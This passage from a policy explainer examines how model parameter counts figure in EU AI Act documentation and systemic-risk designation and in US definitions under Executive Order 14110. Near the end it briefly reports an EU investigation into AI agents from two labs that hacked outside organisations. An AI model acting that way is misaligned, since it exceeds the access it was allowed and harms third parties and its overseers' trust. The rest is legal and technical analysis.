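The band is also redundant for a model like this, because the name goes to all three groups of recipients and open-weight developers commonly include the parameter count in the name. The form's example of a model name is "Llama 3.1-405B".

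The open-source exemption may well release the Apertus developers from this paperwork, but the model's page still points readers to AI Act documentation. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) reports that a successor, Apertus 1.5, went on the EU market on 14 July 2026 in the same two sizes. Its larger version would be in the same size band as the old one, regardless of any improvements the developers made.

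### Who can see the information, and when

Signatories must have the documentation ready when they place a model on the market. They update it when relevant facts change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's market release. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification.

Signatories should give downstream providers the information meant for them, including the parameter-count band, without being asked. Downstream providers can request more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories have 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances, and can protect trade secrets. A downstream provider that wanted the exact parameter count would need to explain why the band was not enough for its product.

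The AI Office receives a completed form only if it requests one. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the office's task at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, typically when a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, is built on a model that another company developed. A provider could therefore document its parameter count correctly for years without any official reading it.

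The European Commission's code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation, but does not require publication. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training data, but this summary does not cover the size of the model.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Each request was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety obligations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30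 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

The fullest public account of the questions is Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. She did not name the recipients but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required training data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

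None of these accounts mentions parameter counts. Annex XI covers parameter counts, so the requests could have included them, but the topics Virkkunen described mostly concern security and copyright. The questions about theft concern the weights, not the parameter count.

The AI Office can also learn a model's size without a formal request. The European Commission says its first choice for assessing compliance is informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the AI Office was already holding before August. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. In a statement on 1 September, Virkkunen repeated that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). By late November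 the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

### Voluntary disclosure

Before the AI Act, developers chose whether to publish a parameter count. Many use model cards, which are short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works, including how its performance differs between groups of people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the format. The original outline has a place for the type of model and for information about its training algorithms and parameters, but no separate entry for the number of parameters. The proposal mainly addressed whether a model was suitable for a given use, and its worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment classifier. Developers of open-weight models later made the parameter count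 a routine part of their cards.

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, in 2020. But its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or data set construction, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Later that year, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI as an example of how the field was becoming less transparent.

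The index has since become an annual survey. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the survey, since the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies with low scores. But most of the companies scored in both years also did worse.

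Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes model size in an indicator called "basic model properties", along with the model's architecture, components, and types of input and output. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing on this or any other indicator of model information. Companies had to disclose all the basic properties to get the point, so some of these six may still have disclosed their parameter counts. The other seven companies may not have disclosed theirs, since they could have scored on a different indicator of model information.

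Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of an annual report on AI, finds that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their most resource-intensive systems. The largest reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this is weak evidence of how big the largest models are, because the leading companies have stopped reporting.

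Disclosure also varies within a company. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index assessed each company by one flagship model, which for OpenAI was o3. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose name gives its approximate parameter count.

Four of the six companies with no points for model information (Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI) have signed the EU code, which commits them to recording an exact parameter count for the AI Office. Signing has made little difference to what the public can see. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies.

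### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Companies have a commercial reason to keep parameter counts secret. A rival that knew a dense model's parameter count could estimate its running cost and compare that with its price. If the rival also knew the quantity of training data, it could work out how the developer split its training budget between model size and data. OpenAI also cites safety, but that reason applies less well to the parameter count alone, because nobody can reproduce a model from its size.

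The Act requires disclosure but restricts what recipients can do with the information. Under Article 53(7), anything that authorities obtain under the article, including trade secrets, is covered by the confidentiality rules in Article 78. According to the code's summary of those rules, recipients must respect intellectual property and confidential business information, and must protect what they receive with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission says providers send their documents to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND.

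These rules largely answer the objection for the AI Office, though a provider still has to trust the Commission's security. They are less reassuring for information that goes to downstream providers, because there can be many of them and some may be competitors. The band gives stronger protection here, because a rival that learns only that a dense model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters can estimate its running cost at best to within a factor of five.

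Outside researchers cannot see parameter counts that the AI Office keeps confidential under Article 78, so documenting those counts does not help them.

### What a recipient can do with the number

The exact count is most useful to the AI Office for checking other entries on the form. The Office also receives the quantity of training data and the training compute, and for a dense model these should fit C ≈ 6 · P · D, where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the Apertus developers reported 7.0 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens but only 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute would be too low for the other two figures by a factor of six. That is far more than the error of about 10% that rounding could cause, or the 30% that the Commission tolerates in compute estimates.

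The check can fail when a developer repeats its data. The form has a field for the size of the training data but none for the number of passes through it. The developer of the Commission's model G went through the same data 164 times, so applying the formula to the size of the data set gives 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 164. An official would have to find the number of passes in the written description of the training process. For a sparse model, using the total parameter count would make the estimate too high.

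National authorities can do this check only much more roughly. For Apertus, they would know only that the model has between 50 billion and 100 billion parameters and was trained on between 15 trillion and 25 trillion tokens. The formula then gives between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the systemic-risk threshold. The parameter band also seems unlikely to help them with their main task, supervising high-risk systems. Whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, for example, depends on how it behaves, which its developers and regulators can test directly.

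The band gives a downstream provider a rough idea of the hardware it needs to run the model itself. A model in the 50B–100B band takes up 100 to 200 gigabytes, which is too large for most single chips. But the form has a separate field for required hardware, which goes only to downstream providers, so they don't have to estimate it from the band. Customers who use the model over the internet, on the model provider's own servers, don't need to know how much memory it takes.

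The band is a poor guide to how well a model performs. The page for swiss-ai's model compares several base models on six tests of general language understanding. Apertus-70B averaged 67.5%, slightly below the 67.7% of OLMo2-32B, which has less than half as many parameters. Apertus-8B averaged 65.8%. The three models are in different bands, yet their averages are within two percentage points of one another. The gap could be wider on harder tasks, but a company choosing between them would learn more from testing them on its own work than from comparing their bands.

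## Parameter count in EU decisions to designate systemic-risk models

The European Commission can designate a general-purpose AI model, by individual decision, as a model with systemic risk, the AI Act's upper tier. Parameter count is one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission must take into account, but for a dense model it adds almost no information once officials know the training compute and the quantity of data. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by early December 2026, so how it applies the criteria in practice is still unknown.

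### Two routes into the upper tier

Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission treats this level as changing over time, so a model that is among the most advanced one year may not be the next.

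Under the current law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can qualify for the systemic-risk tier in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, taking Annex XIII into account, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

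Under the first route, Article 51(2) creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities for any model whose cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's guide figure for general-purpose models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins.

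The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission does not ask for the parameter count at this stage. A provider that used C ≈ 6 · P · D would probably reveal the parameter count anyway when it explained its estimate.

Legally, a model with less compute could also enter the tier by the first route, because Article 51(1)(a) depends on capabilities and the threshold only creates a presumption. But the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it does not expect providers of models below 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or follow the extra safety rules unless it has designated the model. In practice, a capable model below the threshold would therefore enter the tier by designation.

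### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The full list is in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the annex. The Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens
- (c) the amount of training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training
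- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images, including the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each and specific types such as biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
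- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the law presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- (g) the number of registered end-users

The only figure in the annex is the threshold of 10,000 business users, and reaching it settles only criterion (f), not whether the model belongs in the tier. The annex sets no threshold for parameters, assigns no weights to the criteria and does not specify how many of them a model has to meet. It also leaves open whether a large number of parameters should count in favour of designation. A small model that performs as well as a large one is cheaper to run and easier to spread, so a low count could also be a reason to designate.

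The annex lists parameter count first but does not rank its criteria, so this position does not indicate priority. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an "overall assessment" and gives examples of what to consider: the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, autonomy, scalability and tools. The recital does not mention parameters anywhere. Training compute is also missing from the examples, but the recital discusses it at length a few sentences earlier. Because the examples are illustrative, the omission does not remove parameter count from the annex's criteria.

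In its answers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools, both covered by criterion (e), "can be decisive" in a designation. It does not say this about the model's size in those answers.

The first three criteria also overlap. For a dense model, they correspond to P, D and C in the training compute formula, and any two of those determine the third. If the Commission gave all seven criteria equal weight, it would count the scale of training three times.

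Because the Commission "shall" take the criteria into account, it has to find out a model's number of parameters and consider it. A provider could challenge a decision that ignored the number, but if the evidence on capabilities was strong, a court might well decide that the omission made no difference.

### From an alert to a decision

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission "may" designate a model after an alert but does not have to.

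Officials should have little trouble finding the number of parameters, either from the provider's documentation or, for an open-weight model, by counting.

The guidelines describe a hearing for providers that contest a classification under the first route, but not for providers facing designation. The Commission sends the provider a draft of its decision, and the provider can respond and see its file. This procedure is based on Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers individual decisions that adversely affect someone, so a provider facing designation should have the same rights.

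A designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. None of these duties depends on the number of parameters. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law-firm briefing, lists the Commission's enforcement powers, which include obtaining access to a model and requiring measures to reduce its risks.

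Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model that met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) without its provider notifying the Commission. In that case, the provider's duties date from when the model met the condition, not from the Commission's decision, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify.

After a designation under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before making a new request.

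The number of parameters will rarely supply a new reason, because developers choose it before training. By contrast, a model can lose users, and one that matched the most advanced models can fall behind as others improve. A provider could remove some of the parameters and release a smaller version, but the Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same main training run as one model. The original version would still be part of that model, and the annex does not specify which version's parameters to count.

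### Contesting a classification

Parameter count has a second use in the first route. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue, when it submits its notification, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

Paragraph 35 of the European Commission's guidelines distinguishes between two kinds of evidence. Providers "should" include what they know about the model's capabilities, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. They are "strongly advised" to add anything else that may bear on capabilities, and the Commission's examples include:

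- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed them
- training techniques
- the kinds of input and output
- the tools the provider expects the model to use
- the length of text it should be able to handle

Providers are not required to state the parameter count, but leaving it out could be unwise because they have the burden of proof and the Commission can reject arguments that lack sufficient support.

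The parameter count is most useful before training ends, when there are no final benchmark results. A provider can forecast those results with a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, predict a language model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens.

Suppose one company plans to train a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens, and another plans one with 200 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. The formula gives the same compute for both:

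6 × 30 billion × 60 trillion = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

6 × 200 billion × 9 trillion = 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both companies would have to notify the Commission. The first company might argue that its model is too small to make full use of so much data and will perform worse than the compute suggests. To assess this argument, the Commission would need the number of parameters or an equivalent, such as the number of training tokens. If the finished model then matched the leading models on benchmarks, its small size would not help the company.

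The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and will accept a challenge to the presumption only if the arguments "manifestly" call it into question. In this example the compute is just 8% above the threshold, which helps both companies. Safeguards do not help them, because the Commission considers that a model with measures to reduce its systemic risks still presents those risks.

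The provider must meet the upper-tier duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII, so it could consider the same parameter count in two separate decisions.

### A model below the compute threshold

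A hypothetical model shows how the criteria might work together. It is dense, with 100 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Leaving out fine-tuning and artificial data, its training compute is

6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This figure is 40% below the threshold, and the model would stay below it even if the true figure were 30% higher. The provider has therefore not notified the Commission.

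| Criterion | The hypothetical model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 100 billion | little, since the annex has no level to compare it with |
| (b) Data | 10 trillion tokens of carefully filtered text and code | large-scale training |
| (c) Compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 60% of the level that triggers the presumption |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | text and images in, text out | a broad range of uses, but no special hazard such as biological sequences |
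| (e) Capabilities | matches the most advanced models at programming and can work for hours with software tools | a strong case for designation |
| (f) Business users | available to 15,000 in the EU | the law presumes a high impact on the market |
| (g) End-users | 4 million | wide use, with no level to compare it with |

The Commission could make a good case for designating this model, mainly on the evidence for (e), supported by (f) and (g). The provider would point to the model's compute and might argue that skill at programming does not amount to the capabilities of the most advanced models overall. Neither side would gain much from discussing the 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was already larger in 2020, so the number does not distinguish a recent model from a six-year-old one.

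Officials who know (b) and (c) can also calculate (a) without asking:

P ≈ C ÷ (6 · D) = 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) = 10¹¹

When compute and data are rounded to two significant figures, as on the EU's documentation form, the formula gives the parameter count to within about 6%. The provider's own parameter count is therefore not independent evidence of risk. For sparse models, however, the formula estimates only the active parameters, so the total remains unknown.

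Benchmarks make parameter count even less useful. Parameter count, like compute, is usually considered because it helps predict what a model can do, and officials who have tested the model well no longer need that prediction. But benchmarks can miss abilities, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests. A reviewer who distrusted a low score might reasonably consider the scale of the training too, but compute measures that better.

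Now suppose a second model has the same compute and the same benchmark results, but half as many parameters (50 billion) and twice as many training tokens (20 trillion). The two models differ in what they need to run:

| | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at two bytes per parameter | 200 gigabytes | 100 gigabytes |
| Operations to process one token | about 2 × 10¹¹ | about 10¹¹ |

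A thief or a small company could run the second model on half as much hardware, and the same computing budget would produce about twice as much text. If the Commission is concerned about how widely a dangerous ability could spread, the smaller model is more worrying. Compute and benchmarks do not provide this information, which runs against the usual assumption that more parameters mean more risk.

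The number is worth more when other facts are missing. Suppose the developer of the first model had published its weights but not the quantity of training data or the compute. An official could count 100 billion parameters and work out how much data would take the model over the threshold:

D = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion tokens

Two of the small models on the Commission's reference list used 36 trillion tokens, so a total above 17 trillion is quite possible. The official would have good reason to ask the provider how much compute it used. For a model with one billion parameters, the same calculation gives 1,700 trillion tokens, so the official could safely move on to other models.

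### A method for measuring reach

Criteria (f) and (g) concern a model's reach, and researchers have worked out in some detail how the Commission could measure it. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, ran a pool of outside experts to work on classifying models under the Act. Their work led to six studies on subjects including compute thresholds, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach, but parameter count isn't mentioned in any of their titles.

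*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) presents the experts' views, not the Commission's position. They warn that a widely used chatbot with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift the opinions of millions of people, even if each conversation has little effect and the model is far from the most capable. They think such harms are less severe than those a highly capable model might cause, but almost certainly happening already.

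They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, while someone who reads an article that the chatbot wrote does not. Otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models. Each month, companies that offer a model would report:

- how many registered users sent it more than a set number of requests through an app or website
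- how many separate internet addresses did so, where the service requires no registration
- how many users did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model

The reports from apps and websites would cover users that the API figures miss. Suppose a cloud company has 2,000 API customers for a model, and one of them runs a chatbot with 500,000 users. The cloud company would report only 2,000 users, but the chatbot company would report the other 500,000. Officials would add up the reports for each model. This would count some people twice, but the researchers expect that to make little difference.

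They reject public indicators, such as downloads and social media mentions, because these measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they use.

Röttger and colleagues leave two thresholds open because there is too little public data on usage. They expect the threshold for which companies have to report to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. The threshold at which reach becomes relevant to systemic risk might be in the millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either. The existing presumption in criterion (f) is cruder because it applies when 10,000 business users have access to a model, whether or not they use it.

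The proposal is open to legal objections. The researchers do not address whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports, and many of the companies required to report would merely host models that others developed. It is also unclear whether reach alone can justify a designation. Article 3 ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which suggests that it cannot. But Article 51(1)(b) covers models with equivalent capabilities "or an impact", which suggests that it can, and recital 111 also treats reach as a separate ground. The definition in Article 3 is just as binding as Article 51.

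One policy objection to adding popular but weaker models to the upper tier is that its rules mainly address dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks. Adding weaker models would bring more companies under those rules and could distract regulators from the gravest risks. The researchers acknowledge this objection and do not try to settle it.

Parameter count is easy to measure, but neither the annex nor the guidelines explain what harm a given number would indicate. A method for using it would have to specify at least how to treat sparse models, which version to use when a model comes in several sizes, and at what level the number becomes significant. Reach is harder to measure, but it would give the Commission information that it cannot calculate from a model's compute and data.

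### The criteria and designations in 2026

Article 52(4) lets the Commission specify and update the criteria by delegated act, without new legislation, so it could set a threshold for the number of parameters or explain how to count them. Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, and either could extend that by another three.

The Commission does not appear to be prioritizing the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 11 February 2026) reported on an internal Commission document that ranked the additional rules needed under the Act. The Commission had "de-prioritized" these criteria, along with a method for estimating energy consumption. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) adds that a review of the compute threshold was a priority,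 and that it was uncertain whether the lower-ranked items could still follow in 2026. The list concerned new rules, so it did not prevent the Commission from designating a model under the existing annex.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which covers how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that can lead to fines. The regulation does not change the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights.

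In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted the compute threshold updated. The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

The Digital Omnibus also left the role of parameter count unchanged. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV, all of which concern other parts of the Act. It does not change Annexes XI or XIII, which both mention the number of parameters. It restates the Commission's power to amend Annex XIII. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect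 three days later.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Its announcement about the start of enforcement describes the rules for these models but does not name any designated models. The Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but this does not affect whether the models behind ChatGPT are systemic-risk models under the AI Act.

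The Commission's first major investigation under the Act concerns conduct rather than classification. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The lack of designations is unsurprising, because the most advanced models generally use enough compute to enter the tier without one. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The Commission needs Annex XIII mainly for models that perform unusually well for their compute, such as a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one. A low parameter count would be a poor reason to leave such a model out of the tier.

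## Parameter minimums in US definitions and their absence from later state laws

At least four US texts have included a minimum number of parameters in a definition: Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a Massachusetts bill of the same year, and two versions of a federal bill, from 2023 and 2026. None of these minimums is law as of December 2026. Even while the executive order was in force, whether a company had to report to the government depended on training compute. The laws that California and New York later passed on the most advanced models contain no parameter test.

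### The two tests in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that

- learned from a broad body of data
- usually relied on self-supervision in training (the order's word is "generally")
- has "at least tens of billions of parameters"
- suits many different contexts
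- performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against these uses do not exempt a model from the definition. A model must meet all five conditions, and the word "generally" qualifies only the self-supervision condition, so the parameter minimum is strict.

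The reporting duty is in section 4.2. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". They had to describe their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of adversarial testing. The Secretary also had to define the technical conditions that would bring a model under this duty. Until then, the duty applied to "any model" whose training used more than

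- 10²⁶ operations, or
- 10²³ operations, if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

The order counts operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, whereas the EU's AI Act counts only the latter.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the interim test as a second definition. The first definition depends on subjective judgements about a model, while the second is a simple calculation that developers can do themselves. The paper concludes that, for general-purpose models, the compute figure alone determined whether a company had to report. This was also practical, because the order required reports on planned models, and nobody can be sure before training how dangerous a model will be.

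The parameter minimum would have made almost no difference to this test anyway. The largest training set on the European Commission's list of reference models has 36 trillion tokens. For a dense model to reach 10²⁶ operations with that much data, it would need

P ≈ 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹¹

or about 460 billion parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion tokens, 46 times as many as the largest set on the list. Any dense language model that crossed the compute threshold was therefore very likely to have tens of billions of parameters too. Plenty of models had enough parameters but nowhere near enough compute. Llama, with 65.2 billion parameters, used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so its training would have had to be some 180 times larger to trigger the duty.

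The parameter and compute tests could conflict for biological models, because their compute threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A dense model with 5 billion parameters passes 10²³ operations after training on about 3.4 trillion tokens of sequence data. Its developer could have argued that it did not have to report, because the duty covered only dual-use foundation models and this model was too small to qualify. The better reading is that the developer did have to report. Section 4.2(b) refers to "any model" above the threshold, and a biological threshold as low as 10²³ would have little purpose if most models near it were too small to be covered.

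### How the Commerce Department applied the order

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies and individuals to notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

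The proposed rule repeats the order's full definition, including the tens of billions of parameters, but the duty to notify applies to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model meets that definition. The definition matters only for the follow-up questions, several of which are about dual-use foundation models. A company that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model too small to meet the definition would have had to notify the bureau, but could have replied that those questions did not apply to it. The bureau could still have asked about other matters, since the rule did not limit it to the listed topics.

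The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds for models and for computing clusters, which had a separate reporting duty. It noted that 10²⁶ operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed for training. A test based on the parameter minimum would have covered many more companies, because openly available models with tens of billions of parameters were already common.

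The parameter minimum had more influence on a study than on reporting. The order asked for a report on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July, after receiving 332 public comments. The agency assessed the risks that these models add to those of existing technologies, which it took to include foundation models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The parameter count therefore helped determine which models the agency studied and which it used for comparison. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models but not restrict them for now.

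### What "tens of billions" leaves open

The order does not give a figure for the minimum. Read literally, the plural in "at least tens of billions" should mean at least 20 billion, but NTIA treated the minimum as 10 billion. The textbook model with 17.4 billion parameters would meet only NTIA's minimum. NTIA's reading is probably closer to what the drafters meant, because people often use "tens of billions" for any number between 10 billion and 100 billion, but nothing in the order confirms it.

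The order also does not explain how to count. Suppose a model has 9.5 billion parameters in its layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its two vocabulary tables contain

2 × 128,000 × 4,096 ≈ 1.05 billion parameters

so it has more than 10 billion with the tables and fewer without them. For sparse models, the order does not specify whether the parameters that are idle at any step count towards the minimum. NTIA called one sparse model, Mixtral 8x7B, a dual-use foundation model without explaining which count it had used.

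Pruning, which removes some of a finished model's parameters, usually to make it cheaper to run, could also take a model below the minimum. A developer, or anyone who had downloaded the model, could prune it from 11 billion parameters to 9 billion and keep most of its abilities, including dangerous ones. On NTIA's reading, the original would meet the minimum but the pruned version would not.

One advantage of a vague parameter minimum is that developers cannot safely design a model to fall just below it. The vagueness also did little harm while reporting requirements depended on compute. If a law had imposed fines based on parameter count, companies with models of between 10 and 20 billion parameters would have needed a clearer minimum.

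### A small but dangerous model

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, many of them the outputs of a much larger model. The result is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Its training compute is

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The company would not have had to report under the order. The model has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, even though it has one of the dangerous abilities in the definition, and its compute is about 1/140 of the interim reporting threshold.

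A realistic biological tool could go uncovered in the same way. According to NTIA, some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A tool with 500 million parameters would have to be trained on about 33 trillion tokens to reach even the lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

The Commerce Department could have responded by lowering the compute threshold, since the order required it to update the technical conditions regularly. The parameter minimum might then finally have mattered, because a company with an 8-billion-parameter model could have objected that the department was extending a duty about dual-use foundation models to a model outside the definition. The department could have pointed to the order's own biological threshold, which also covered small models. Congress or the president could have ended the argument by changing the definition,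 but the department could not.

NTIA criticised the parameter condition in its 2024 report, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet the definition, had scored higher on several benchmarks than the company's older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough. Llama 3 8B did not exist when the White House wrote the order. The agency argued more broadly that better algorithms, designs and chips can gradually make any numerical threshold outdated, including one based on compute. It accepted such thresholds as a first step in finding models that deserve closer attention, but wanted the government to develop definitions that also considered other factors. Its list of ten factors begins with the number of parameters and includes training data, versatility, measured capabilities and how many people use the model.

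The agency also described harms that do not require a large model. A personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video, and people were already using open-weight models far below 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. These examples are weaker evidence against the definition than the Llama comparison, because the order was aimed at threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. But they show that a parameter minimum is a poor way to decide which models can cause serious harm in general.

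*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that partly redundant backup measures can be useful, and gives parameter count and data set size as candidates. But a backup can catch models that the main test misses only if meeting either measure is enough. The order's definition required a model to meet every condition, so its parameter minimum could only exclude models.

No court had to settle these questions, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as one of 78 revoked actions, without giving a separate reason for each. The bureau's proposed rule also relied on the Defense Production Act, which remained in force, but the instruction to collect these reports had come from the order.

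### The Massachusetts bill

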